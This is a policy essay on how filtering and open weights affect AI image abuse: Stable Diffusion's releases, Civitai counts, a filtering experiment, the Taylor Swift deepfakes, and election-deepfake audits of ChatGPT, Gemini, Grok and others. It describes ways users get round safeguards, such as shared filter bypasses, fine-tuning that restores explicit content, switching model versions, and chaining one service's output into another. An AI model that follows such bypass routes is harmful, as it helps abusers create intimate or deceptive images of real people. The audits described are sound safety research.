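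They accepted that AI generators for offensive content were probably inevitable, but replied "not this soon". Stable Diffusion came out less than five months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Even if such generators were inevitable, a delay of a year or two would have given legislators, schools and police some time to prepare, which would have reduced the harm if they had used it.

A different argument concerns power. Mostaque told Olson that control of these models should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". Smith (2023), in *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*, reports the example of Ukraine, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT at the time. Mostaque said that if OpenAI had been the only provider of image models, a whole country under attack would have gone without them. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made it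 difficult or impossible to operate there consistently with its mission.

This argument holds whether or not restriction displaces abuse. Midjourney's worldwide ban on pictures of Xi Jinping would be objectionable even if nobody could get round it. Open weights also gave smaller companies something to build on, and Mostaque says that Midjourney mixed Stable Diffusion into version 3 of its model. But a few people also make the decision to publish, and nobody can reverse it. Olson objected that democracy needs governance, and she saw little sign of oversight. Mostaque answered that several thousand developers and supporters had discussed on Discord when it would be safe to publish, but this gave no comparable say to the people whose faces might end up in the pictures.

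Concern about concentrated power is also not an argument for any particular training set. Stability AI could have taken control away from people in Palo Alto by publishing a model trained on far fewer nude images.

Supporters of open release say it lets outsiders check a model. "When they're open, everyone can check it," Mostaque said. In late 2023 Brooks, then Stability AI's head of public policy, wrote in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that researchers and authorities can inspect an open model for flaws and develop fixes, whereas with a closed model they may have to trust the developer. LAION-5B supports his argument. Outsiders could find abuse images in it because LAION had published the collection, while Midjourney has disclosed nothing that would allow a similar search. But this scrutiny comes after release. By the time researchers had examined the data, users had copied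 the model many times, and Runway's later withdrawal of version 1.5 did not remove those copies.

Brooks was franker about abuse than Mostaque had been. He acknowledged that open models "pose unique challenges" for preventing misuse, and proposed four layers of defence:

- Developers clean the training data and adjust the model before release.
- Companies that host a model filter prompts and images.
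- The law punishes people who misuse it.
- Social media platforms and others use AI to detect what gets through.

Someone who runs the model at home avoids the second layer. Stable Diffusion 1.x was also released with little of the first layer, so for that model the plan relied on catching users or detecting their images afterwards.

Finally, supporters argued that nearly all users are harmless. Mostaque expected 99 per cent of them to have good intentions, and Smith quotes him telling TechCrunch that some people are "simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity". The 99 per cent was a guess, though it may be close. Brooks reported more than 100 million downloads of Stability AI's models and cited an estimate that Stable Diffusion was behind up to 80 per cent of all AI-generated imagery, most of which presumably did not cause the kind of harm that NCII does. But Mostaque said in November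 2022 that millions of people were using Stable Diffusion each day, so the remaining 1 per cent would be more than 10,000 people.

One argument for open release is that most users are harmless, so policy should punish those who aren't. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) makes this case most fully. Its author, Ryan Khurana, was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a company that sells generative AI. He argued that people who break the law with a tool should answer for it, and that nobody proposes to restrict Photoshop or the internet because criminals use them. He also wrote that open models had let people rebuild many of DALL-E 2's features at much lower cost. He did not argue that restrictions merely move abuse elsewhere. Stability AI made a similar argument about responsibility in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a May 2023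 statement to the House of Representatives, which said that, as with a paintbrush or Photoshop, "the user ultimately determines the content".

Punishing users is a sound principle and would be needed under any release policy, but it is hard to enforce. A person who makes images on a home computer leaves no record with a developer, and a victim may never learn who made them. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew add that police had told some victims simply to "go offline".

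### Eshoo's letter and the quarrel over costs and benefits

Khurana was answering Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, who had written to the White House in September 2022. In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she expressed "grave concerns about the recent unsafe release" of Stable Diffusion. She contrasted it with DALL-E 2, said that people had predictably misused Stable Diffusion at once, and wrote that Stability AI knew or should have known they would. She called such models "dual-use tools" that could lead to child sexual abuse imagery and disinformation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. She asked the National Security Advisor and the White House science office to act with whatever powers they had, including export controls.

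Export controls were an awkward remedy because they restrict what may leave a country, and by September people around the world already had the file. Mostaque had told Olson in August that developers in Russia had replicated the model. Controls could at most have affected the next release. Eshoo's complaint that the abuse was foreseeable is stronger, because celebrity deepfakes had appeared on 4chan days before Stability AI published the weights.

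Casper, Christoffersen and Yew held OpenAI responsible as well as Stability AI. They praised DALL-E 2's safeguards, since users reported trying to get past them, failing and losing their accounts. But OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible and had described much of its method, and Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 had been a main source of inspiration. They asked developers to limit what a model can do, limit who can use it, and publish an honest account of its harms and benefits. They thought general-purpose image generators failed that last test because they offered little beyond entertainment.

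Readers attacked this judgement in the comments. One asked whether somebody in the 1910s should have given up on film because it was merely entertaining and useful for propaganda. Another noted that voyeurs use cameras, yet society does not restrict cameras because of it, and thought that image generators could be very useful in teaching. The authors agreed about teaching but suggested that a model trained on a smaller, more suitable set of pictures would serve that purpose with less risk. They denied wanting a ban.

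The camera comparison shows that societies tolerate some sexual abuse in order to have useful tools, but that doesn't justify a developer leaving out a cheap safeguard. Training on cleaner data was also an alternative in 2022 to either publishing Stable Diffusion as it stood or having no image generators, because the resulting model could still have drawn landscapes, cartoons and slides.

One commenter asked how many people were being harmed and suggested it might be a hundred a year. The authors cited a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online, years before these tools existed. Neither number measures how much harm Stable Diffusion added.

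A reader who had spent a week with the model raised a further, practical objection, that photorealistic fakes took a long time to make and Photoshop was probably easier. That may have been true for a newcomer using a simple interface, but it soon went out of date. A fine-tuning technique released in September 2022 let people teach the model a new face from a handful of pictures. It first needed 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has, but volunteers reduced this to eight gigabytes in three weeks. Mostaque cited their work as proof of what an open community can do. It is a fair example, but the work also removed much of the difficulty that had protected people who were not famous. Kamachee and colleagues write that early abuse mostly targeted celebrities, and that personalised models extended it to almost anyone with a few photographs online.

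### What followed

In November 2022, Mostaque was not worried. He said that 4chan had had the model for ten weeks and that its users had basically produced grotesque bodies that gave them nightmares. But the celebrity deepfakes had appeared in August, and by November Reddit had closed several communities devoted to AI-generated pornography for breaking its rules on non-consensual intimate media.

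The trade grew quickly over the next two years, according to estimates collected by Kamachee and colleagues. ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, found that discussion threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023. The research company Graphika counted 34 providers of synthetic NCII whose websites drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. In early 2025, police arrested dozens of people in connection with an international online group devoted to AI-generated CSAM, which had hundreds of members.

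The best-known figure comes from the CyberTipline, the American reporting system for child sexual exploitation. Reports that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Some concern text, such as guides to grooming children, or "nudify" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, so the totals are not counts of images. They also do not separate open-weight models from hosted services, so the increase cannot be attributed to Stable Diffusion.

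The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, looks at the material itself. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) records 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Reports containing such material, each of which may cover many files, rose from 193 to 491, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

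| What the organisation counted | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline reports involving generative AI | 4,700 (2023) | 67,000 (2024) | up 1,325 per cent |
| IWF: realistic AI images and videos | about 7,040 (2024, implied) | 8,029 (2025) | up 14 per cent |
| IWF: AI videos | 13 (2024) | 3,443 (2025) | about 265 times as many |
| IWF: reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 (2024) | 491 (2025) | up 154 per cent |

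The IWF's three measures cover the same two years but rose at very different rates. If the videos are all part of the total of 8,029, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, and video accounts for the whole increase. This doesn't necessarily mean that offenders made fewer pictures. The IWF cautions that its video count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The count also may not reflect a change in severity. The IWF put 65 per cent of the 2025 videos in Category A, the most extreme class in British law, and Desmarais (2026), in *‘Infinite violations’*, reports the IWF's view that AI-generated material is more extreme than older kinds.

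Findings from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) about offenders' tools point towards models that people can modify. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that generative models can be fine-tuned on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the children in them again. A mainstream hosted service would not knowingly allow this, but someone using a home computer needs no one's approval. The IWF also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025, when its video count jumped. This fits the account by Kamachee and colleagues that a few open-weight models, mainly Stable Diffusion and a later family called Flux, drove the abuse of image generators. However, the match is only in timing and type of tool, because the IWF's totals do not show how many of the 8,029 files came from each kind of model.

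DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had similar abilities and reached the public within months of each other in 2022. Researchers found communities, specialised variants and commercial services for sexual deepfakes around Stable Diffusion, but no such trade around DALL-E 2. This difference alone doesn't show that Stable Diffusion increased abuse, because abusers may have gathered where nobody stopped them and would otherwise have used another tool. But if the amount of abuse were fixed, a new and easier tool would only have drawn people away from older ones. Instead, threads, visitors and reports all increased. Some of that increase must reflect greater attention and better detection, and hosted tools may have contributed too. Unless these explain nearly all of it, Stable Diffusion and the tools built on it brought in people who had not been making such images before. Showing whether restricting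 access would reduce the number of people making them requires evidence from cases where somebody restricted it.

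## Stable Diffusion 2.0: open weights trained without explicit images

In November 2022, three months after the first Stable Diffusion, Stability AI published version 2.0. Anyone could still download the weights, but the company had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Many users objected and kept using version 1. Stability AI had now released similar models with and without the filter, which allows a rough comparison of how people use each.

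### What Stability AI changed

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says the company removed adult content from an aesthetic subset of LAION-5B using a classifier from LAION. The classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely the picture is to be unsafe. According to the model card hosted by Microsoft Azure, the threshold for version 2.0 was 0.1, so the developers discarded even pictures with fairly low scores.

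Mostaque explained the decision on Discord, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He said an open model must not contain both children and pornography, so Stability AI had to remove one or the other. Having both worried him because a model that has learned two subjects separately can often combine them, even if no training picture shows them together. Stability AI could not rely on its optional safety filter to catch the result.

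Removing images of children from the training data would have made the model useless for illustrating a school textbook or a family scene. It might also have failed to prevent abuse, since Creţu and colleagues found that such filtering gives open-weight models no protection.

Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed with Stability AI's support. It replaced CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on data it never disclosed. Mostaque said that OpenAI's data had included many celebrities and artists and that LAION's did not, so the new model was worse at drawing famous faces and imitating living painters. He denied removing artists on purpose. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

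The new encoder complicates comparison between the two versions. Early abuse of version 1 mostly targeted celebrities, and a model that can reproduce few famous faces is less useful for such abuse, regardless of how its developer handled nudity.

### The users' protest

On Reddit and Discord, users accused Stability AI of censorship. Artnet News quotes one who asked what had happened to the model "being a snapshot of the internet". Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022) quotes another: "From heroes to villains in just over a month". Some felt that Stability AI, which had criticised OpenAI for controlling what people could make, was now doing the same.

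One group set out to raise $25 million to train its own model on 75 million explicit images. Mercury notes that the group still planned to leave out children. So even a project founded to oppose the filter accepted Mostaque's point that a model should not contain both children and explicit images.

Mostaque replied that nobody had given him a good reason to publish a model containing both, and that users who wanted explicit images could put them back by fine-tuning. He compared the model to a pizza base to which people add their own toppings. He said it is much easier to add content to a trained model than to take it out, which is also why OpenAI had preferred to filter too much from DALL-E 2's data. He thus conceded that the filter only made explicit images harder to produce, since anyone with suitable pictures and some skill could undo it.

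Other users complained about ordinary pictures of people. Two weeks after the release, Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". OpenAI's filter had similarly left fewer women in its data. Stability AI produced version 2.1 by training 2.0 further with a looser filter, which it said still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. The model card gives the new threshold as 0.98, so this extra training left out only pictures that the classifier scored as almost certainly explicit. Figures for "version 2.x" therefore combine a strictly filtered model with one that had some later training on much less strictly filtered data.

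The same complaint returned in 2024 with Stable Diffusion 3, which struggled to draw human bodies. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3’s Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reports that some users blamed the removal of adult content, though companies that had built products on Stable Diffusion worried more about the new licence. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested several Stable Diffusion models and variants in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* and found version 3 the safest. But when prompts asked for harmful content, only 55 per cent of its images were free of it, against an average of 35.5 per cent across the models tested.

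### What the counts on Civitai show

Civitai is a website where hobbyists share fine-tuned variants of image generators and the pictures they make with them. Kamachee and colleagues used three search terms to find explicit images on the site that users had tagged with each version of Stable Diffusion. They also counted the variants labelled explicit. They later added SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in July 2023. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

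| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for explicit images | at least 179,345 | 128 | at least 300,000 |
| Explicit variants | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit variants for each other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other variants (implied) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |

The first row gives minimum figures because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results per search.

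Version 1.x has about 1,400 times as many hits as version 2.x and 199 times as many explicit variants. These figures overstate the filter's effect because they don't account for how little people used version 2.x. People also made about 81 times as many non-explicit variants of version 1.x, such as watercolour styles and cartoon characters. Dividing the number of explicit variants by the ratio of explicit to other variants gives about 75,700 others for version 1.x (37,075 / 0.49) and 930 for version 2.x (186 / 0.20).

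The 199-fold difference is therefore the product of two factors:

199 ≈ 81 × 2.45.

The factor of 81 reflects general popularity, and only the factor of 2.45 reflects a change in the mix of explicit and harmless variants. If version 2.x had attracted as many harmless variants as version 1.x and kept its own ratio of explicit to harmless ones, it would have had about 15,100 explicit variants, 59 per cent fewer than version 1.x. That would still be a large reduction, but smaller than the 99.5 per cent difference in the raw counts.

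The filter may also explain part of the 81. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who said that people abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make explicit images. If those people would otherwise have made harmless variants too, the filter also reduced the number of those. Others would have left because version 2.0 had trouble drawing people. But users also missed the artists' styles and celebrities lost with the old encoder, and version 1 had a three-month start, during which volunteers had built tools around it. The counts cannot separate these causes. Kamachee and colleagues write of a "correspondence" between filtering and reduced explicit use, and accept that changes in the model's design or the community's preferences may have contributed.

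Explicit use rose again when SDXL came out, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on explicit images. SDXL's technical report gives no details about such images, and the inference rests largely on how people used the model. It would therefore be circular to use it as evidence that the training data caused that use. CXOToday's *Stability AI’s Text-to-Image Model*, however, reports that Joe Penna, who spoke for the company, said it had filtered unsafe imagery from the training data.

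Alibaba says it filtered all the training data for its video model Wan 2.1 for explicit content, yet Kamachee and colleagues find the Wan 2.x family heavily used for explicit videos. Both accounts could be right if the filter was loose, since even a threshold of 0.98 counts as filtering. Outsiders learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data unless it also reports how strictly it filtered and what remained.

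All these counts cover explicit material in general, which Kamachee and colleagues use as a proxy for NCII. Many of the variants may depict invented people, and one popular variant can be used for more abuse than many that are rarely downloaded. The proxy seems reasonable for comparing versions of the same model, but the factor of 2.45 does not measure how much the filter reduced the number of victims.

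### The older model stayed in use

People who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, which was free and already on many computers. In *NSFW Filtering*, a Hugging Face user called R2P2 advised others not to move to version 2 if they wanted to keep making adult art, and kept both versions installed.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained popular for years. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found that people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, nearly three times as often as the main Flux model, even though Runway had withdrawn the original from that site in August 2024. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that version 1.5 was the most common starting point for the variants on Civitai.

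A more recent study of sexual deepfakes on 4chan, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), found that SDXL and other Stable Diffusion models accounted for 42.4 per cent of the images that abusers had generated as whole scenes, and Flux for 15.3 per cent. The study does not separate version 1 from version 2, but version 2 probably contributed little, given the Civitai counts. SDXL alone was used for 36.4 per cent of the celebrity images but only 18.2 per cent of those showing other people.

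Both sides of the dispute can therefore use this case. People made few explicit variants of the filtered model, which supports those who say that a developer's choices affect abuse. But many users kept the unfiltered model, as the displacement claim predicts. Nobody counted how many people tried version 2, failed to get an explicit image and gave up, so there is no figure for d, the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere. For people who already had version 1, d was probably close to 1, since they only had to open the old program.

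Displacement is unusually easy under those conditions. A person whom Midjourney refuses may never have installed a model and may not know which one to look for, so a high d among Stable Diffusion's existing users is weak evidence about what that person would do.

The case also leaves open what would have happened if Stability AI had filtered version 1. Without an unfiltered version to keep using, people who wanted explicit images would have had to fine-tune the model themselves, return to older tools or wait for another company to release a less restricted model. The 186 explicit variants of version 2 show that fine-tuning could restore such content. Few people did this, but they had little reason to while version 1 was available, so the count doesn't show how many would have done it otherwise.

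A filter on a later model mainly limits the risk that model adds. It can reduce total risk further when the new model is much better than the old one, because people who keep using the old one then get worse images. Version 2.0 offered higher resolution but drew people badly, so users who wanted sexual images lost very little by staying with version 1.

### A controlled test of filtering

Comparing Stable Diffusion's versions cannot isolate the effect of the training data, because Stability AI changed several things at once. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) instead trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the data. (Friedrich is affiliated with Black Forest Labs, which develops Flux and supplied computing power for the study.) The researchers used about 8 million captioned images, of which a classifier had labelled 1.2 per cent unsafe. They trained one model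 on the full set and one without the unsafe images, then raised the unsafe share to 5 and 9.6 per cent by duplicating unsafe images. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to provoke unsafe pictures.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, although the effect levelled off. The share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. With harmless prompts, between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of each model's output was flagged as unsafe, roughly the classifier's own error rate, so an ordinary user would not notice whether the developer had filtered the data.

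The researchers define "unsafe" broadly enough to include weapons, violence and self-harm. The training data affected nudity and sexual content most consistently, which makes sense because a model must have seen bodies to draw them well. Filtering made little difference to whether a scene humiliates somebody, which depends more on context. The results are therefore somewhat more encouraging for sexual images than the overall figures suggest, but the researchers did not test NCII or CSAM.

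Most of the unsafe output remained after filtering. Friedrich and colleagues describe the rise from 1.2 per cent unsafe images in the training data to 20.6 per cent in the output as a 17-fold amplification, but the output rate was still 16.6 per cent with no images labelled unsafe in the training data. Missed images do not explain this, because removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6 per cent. They suspect that the model assembles unsafe scenes from harmless parts, and Mostaque had the same worry about children and pornography. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe content lowered the rate to 9.6 per cent, so an encoder can change a model's behaviour independently of the training pictures.

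Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality in this experiment, which seems to contradict the experience of version 2.0's users. The difference is probably due to how much each filter discarded. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2 per cent of the images, whereas Stability AI's first threshold removed many harmless pictures of people. The experiment's quality scores also come mainly from general scenes and might miss a decline in how well a model draws hands or bodies. A developer can probably remove clearly explicit images with little loss of quality, but the loss grows as it lowers the threshold to catch doubtful ones.

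Further training weakened the benefit of filtering, even unintentionally. The researchers fine-tuned their models on a small collection of attractive photographs that all four classifiers considered safe. Unsafe output from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, and its advantage over the model with the most unsafe data shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the models generally more capable and realistic. Hobbyists often fine-tune open-weight models, which is one reason for developers to add post-training safeguards as well. Fine-tuning on explicit pictures to undo the filter would presumably erode the benefit much further.

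## How well the filters on hosted services hold

Users of a hosted service cannot retrain its model or switch off its filters, both of which people did with Stable Diffusion. They can still look for requests that the filters miss and tell others what worked.

### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on 4chan and X. One post reportedly got more than 47 million views before it came down. X said it would suspend accounts that shared the images, but copies kept appearing there and on other platforms. X blocked searches for Swift's name on 27 January and allowed them again two days later.

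The evidence that the Taylor Swift images came from Microsoft Designer, a hosted image generator, is strong but indirect. Members of a group on Telegram, a messaging app, had discussed how to get past the filters on Microsoft's image tools to make pornographic pictures of celebrities. Graphika traced the Swift images to a 4chan community whose users had set one another a daily challenge. Microsoft then changed Designer's model to prevent further abuse, which suggests it took the link seriously.

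By then Stable Diffusion had been free to download for 17 months, and its filter was optional. If people in these groups used Microsoft's tool anyway, they presumably found it easier or liked the results better. They seem to have preferred the hosted service, whereas under the displacement claim abusers move to open weights after hosted services turn them away. A filter that discourages one person working alone may also do little against groups like these, because once one member finds a way through, the rest can copy it.

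Outsiders can't easily tell whether Microsoft's fix held, because only Microsoft can see how many similar requests Designer has refused or missed. The nearest public test came about six weeks later, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a non-profit that monitors online hate speech, tried to make misleading election pictures with several services, including Microsoft's Image Creator. Free Malaysia Today's *AI tools can generate misleading election images, claim researchers* (2024) reports that Image Creator blocked every request for a picture of a candidate. Microsoft could evidently enforce a rule about named people, though the test did not cover sexual images.

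The fix applied only to Microsoft's products. In August 2025, a journalist got explicit images of Swift from Grok, the chatbot on X. In autumn 2026, researchers still got recent OpenAI and Google models to make sexual images that the companies forbid.

### What auditors found in 2024 and 2025

Most of the public audits described here concern election images, which are much easier to test than sexual ones. A researcher who persuades a service to make a sexual image of a real person has created what the filter is meant to prevent, and testing with images of children would be a crime in many countries. A fake picture of a ballot box harms nobody until someone circulates it. The public was also worried about elections, and Greene et al. (2025) cite a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned that organisations would use AI to spread false information during the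 2024 campaign.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 prompts about that election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Image Creator and DreamStudio, Stability AI's hosted service. The tools produced election disinformation in 41 per cent of cases. Midjourney did worst, at 65 per cent, so the other three must have averaged about 33 per cent.

The results varied sharply by subject, which the averages don't show. ChatGPT Plus, like Image Creator, blocked every request for a picture of a candidate. But when the testers asked for false scenes of voting, such as tampering with ballots, the four tools together failed 59 per cent of the time. A company can use a list to block candidates' names, but a picture of ballots in the wrong place contains no forbidden name or object, and whether it is deceptive depends on how someone presents it.

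Later tests found large differences between companies, and between products of the same company. In August 2024, *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024) found that Grok was at least 35 per cent more likely than DALL-E and Midjourney to make false images about the news. The Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Grok allowed all of them, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, and Sora, OpenAI's video app, was highly restricted. OpenAI was therefore applying a stricter policy in Sora than in ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's leniency was probably a choice.

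### The Brennan Center's two rounds

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested services twice before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the tests, which Ahmed helped carry out.

*The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) concluded in September, from tests of six models, that people could easily bypass the election safeguards. All six chatbots rejected false claims based on the biographies and posts of people who deny election results, even under pressure. But in the image tests, every tool produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. Most chatbots then failed to recognise such fakes as AI-generated,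 even some they had made themselves.

The researchers ran the image prompts again in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that OpenAI was the only company behind the six generators to have made real safety improvements. The services in the study included ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and the video company Runway.

| Service | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
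|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes; the fast version removed a "fictional" label that the slower one insisted on | Cartoons, or a refusal |
| Gemini | Convincing fakes with a visible watermark | More realistic fakes with no visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Convincing fakes | Little change |

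Gemini's images still carried an invisible watermark, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Voters would need software to detect it.

Some of the refusals in these tests were only partial. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway drew the scene with ordinary post instead. Ahmed and his colleagues then gave that picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, which it did. This is a small example of displacement that involved no open-weight model. Someone blocked by one hosted service can complete the image on another if the second has weaker rules or does not detect what the first blocked. Researchers looking for weaknesses are more likely to try this than ordinary users are.

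### OpenAI's cartoons

According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company now responds to requests for images that show election interference, or that might discourage voting, with cartoon-like illustrations. OpenAI announced the change on 20 October. The cartoon style is meant to make viewers less likely to mistake an invented scene for evidence, while leaving room for satire and commentary. Using a cartoon to interfere with an election still breaks OpenAI's rules.

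Offering a cartoon in place of a realistic image is a sensible way to reduce the burden of overblocking. A filter that can only allow or refuse must treat a satirist and a fraudster alike when they ask for the same scene. A cartoon gives the satirist most of what he wants but is of little use to a fraudster who needs a photograph. The approach would help much less with intimate imagery, which can humiliate someone even when it is plainly fake.

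The measure did not always work. *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (Pearl, 2026) describes a test for the news site Gizmodo. ChatGPT first gave Pearl a cartoon of election fraud, but produced a photorealistic version when he asked for one. It had earlier refused the same kind of follow-up request from a reporter at CNET, a technology site. *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes*, in Tom's Guide, also found that the feature worked. OpenAI's head of elections, Josh Lawson, had told CNET that the measure was meant to add "another layer of friction", but Pearl thought it added rather little.

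Pearl also tried his request on Gemini, which refused it outright, even though the Brennan Center had just reported that Gemini was getting worse. The two results are compatible because the Brennan Center used a set of prompts and Pearl used only one, and a service may refuse one fake while making a similar one. His ChatGPT result is just as limited, since one success in two follow-up requests, his and CNET's, is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent.

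NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found in late October that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures repeating false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases (*Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). As OpenAI describes it, the cartoon rule covers interference and discouraging people from voting, so a fake that merely embarrasses a candidate may fall outside it.

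If so, ChatGPT's weak point has changed since 2024. It used to refuse pictures of candidates, while the tools in that year's audit often failed to block voting scenes. It now has a specific defence for voting scenes and depicts politicians much more readily. OpenAI had meanwhile moved away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas, so part of this change comes from a decision about what to permit.

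### What a test success rate measures

NewsGuard's 80 per cent and the rates of just over 1 per cent that OpenAI published for ChatGPT Images 2.5 measure different things. NewsGuard counted images that repeated a false claim about a candidate, while OpenAI counted images that broke its own rules, across many kinds of forbidden content. An image can fail NewsGuard's test without breaking OpenAI's rules. Before comparing two rates, a reader needs to know what the testers asked for and what they counted as a failure.

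The chance of getting past a filter also depends on the number of tries. Website Planet explains that researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate began with a plain prompt and then edited it to avoid the safeguards, as a determined abuser would. If each test consisted of exactly two requests, each with the same independent chance of success, a combined rate of 41 per cent would mean that someone who asked only once would succeed about 23 per cent of the time, since 1 − (1 − 0.23)² is roughly 0.41.

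Whether someone who keeps trying will eventually succeed depends on why the filter fails. If every forbidden request has a 41 per cent chance of getting through on each try, five tries give a 93 per cent chance of at least one success. If instead 41 per cent of requests always get through and the rest never do, repeating a blocked request doesn't help. Real filters fall somewhere in between. The 2024 results for ChatGPT Plus looked partly like the second case, because it blocked every request for an image of a candidate. Pearl's and CNET's different results look more like the first case, although the two reporters asked for different scenes.

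For some harms, one successful request is enough. A single picture may be enough to humiliate a former partner, and one post of generated images of Taylor Swift was viewed tens of millions of times. A service that blocks 99 per cent of abusive requests can therefore still fail a victim if the abuser keeps trying, unless it also suspends him.

Testers choose requests that a service should refuse, so these rates measure how the service responds to hostile use, not how common that use is. A lax service with few users may produce fewer abusive images than a strict one with hundreds of millions. EconoTimes similarly notes that the Brennan Center's tests did not measure how many voters saw such material or whether it changed anyone's vote.

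Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In its 2024 report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that X users' fact-checks of AI images were rising by 130 per cent a month, but part of that rise may reflect more people writing fact-checks. By 26 October 2026, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes, but the count does not separate claims that used AI from those that did not. False claims about elections spread long before image generators existed, and many do not rely on images.

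### Repair after release

When a filter on a hosted service fails, the company can change the service for every user at once. In the spring, for example, ChatGPT users could get round a refusal by switching to the faster version. OpenAI had closed that gap by October, and nobody could go back to the spring version. Stability AI could not make such a change for people who had kept copies of the first Stable Diffusion.

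The same control lets a company make its service worse, as Google and Meta did between the Brennan Center's two rounds. Neither company necessarily meant to help anyone deceive voters. Companies often replace their models, and a new one may handle an old request differently. An audit of a hosted service therefore goes out of date quickly and needs regular repeating.

A host can also look for patterns across many requests. Ahmed recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets, some of which had already published them. That case involved text, but a host can investigate images in the same way. *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) describes the company's effort, set up before the midterms, to prevent misuse and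 stop models from acting in a rogue way. When OpenAI finds abuse, it can close accounts and report illegal images, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model never sees the requests.

Users give up some privacy for this protection, because a company cannot find abuse without examining their requests. OpenAI says it monitors with privacy safeguards and clear review processes, but its customers largely have to trust that it does.

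A host can also mark every image it generates. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to its images and is adding an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot. It has also previewed a public tool that checks for both, which helps people trace a fake that the filters missed. But the tool works only on OpenAI's images, and someone running an open-weight model at home can leave the marks out.

Patching a filter or adding a watermark doesn't remove images that people have already copied. Microsoft could make new images of Taylor Swift harder to produce, but removing the existing ones was up to X and the other sites where people had posted them.

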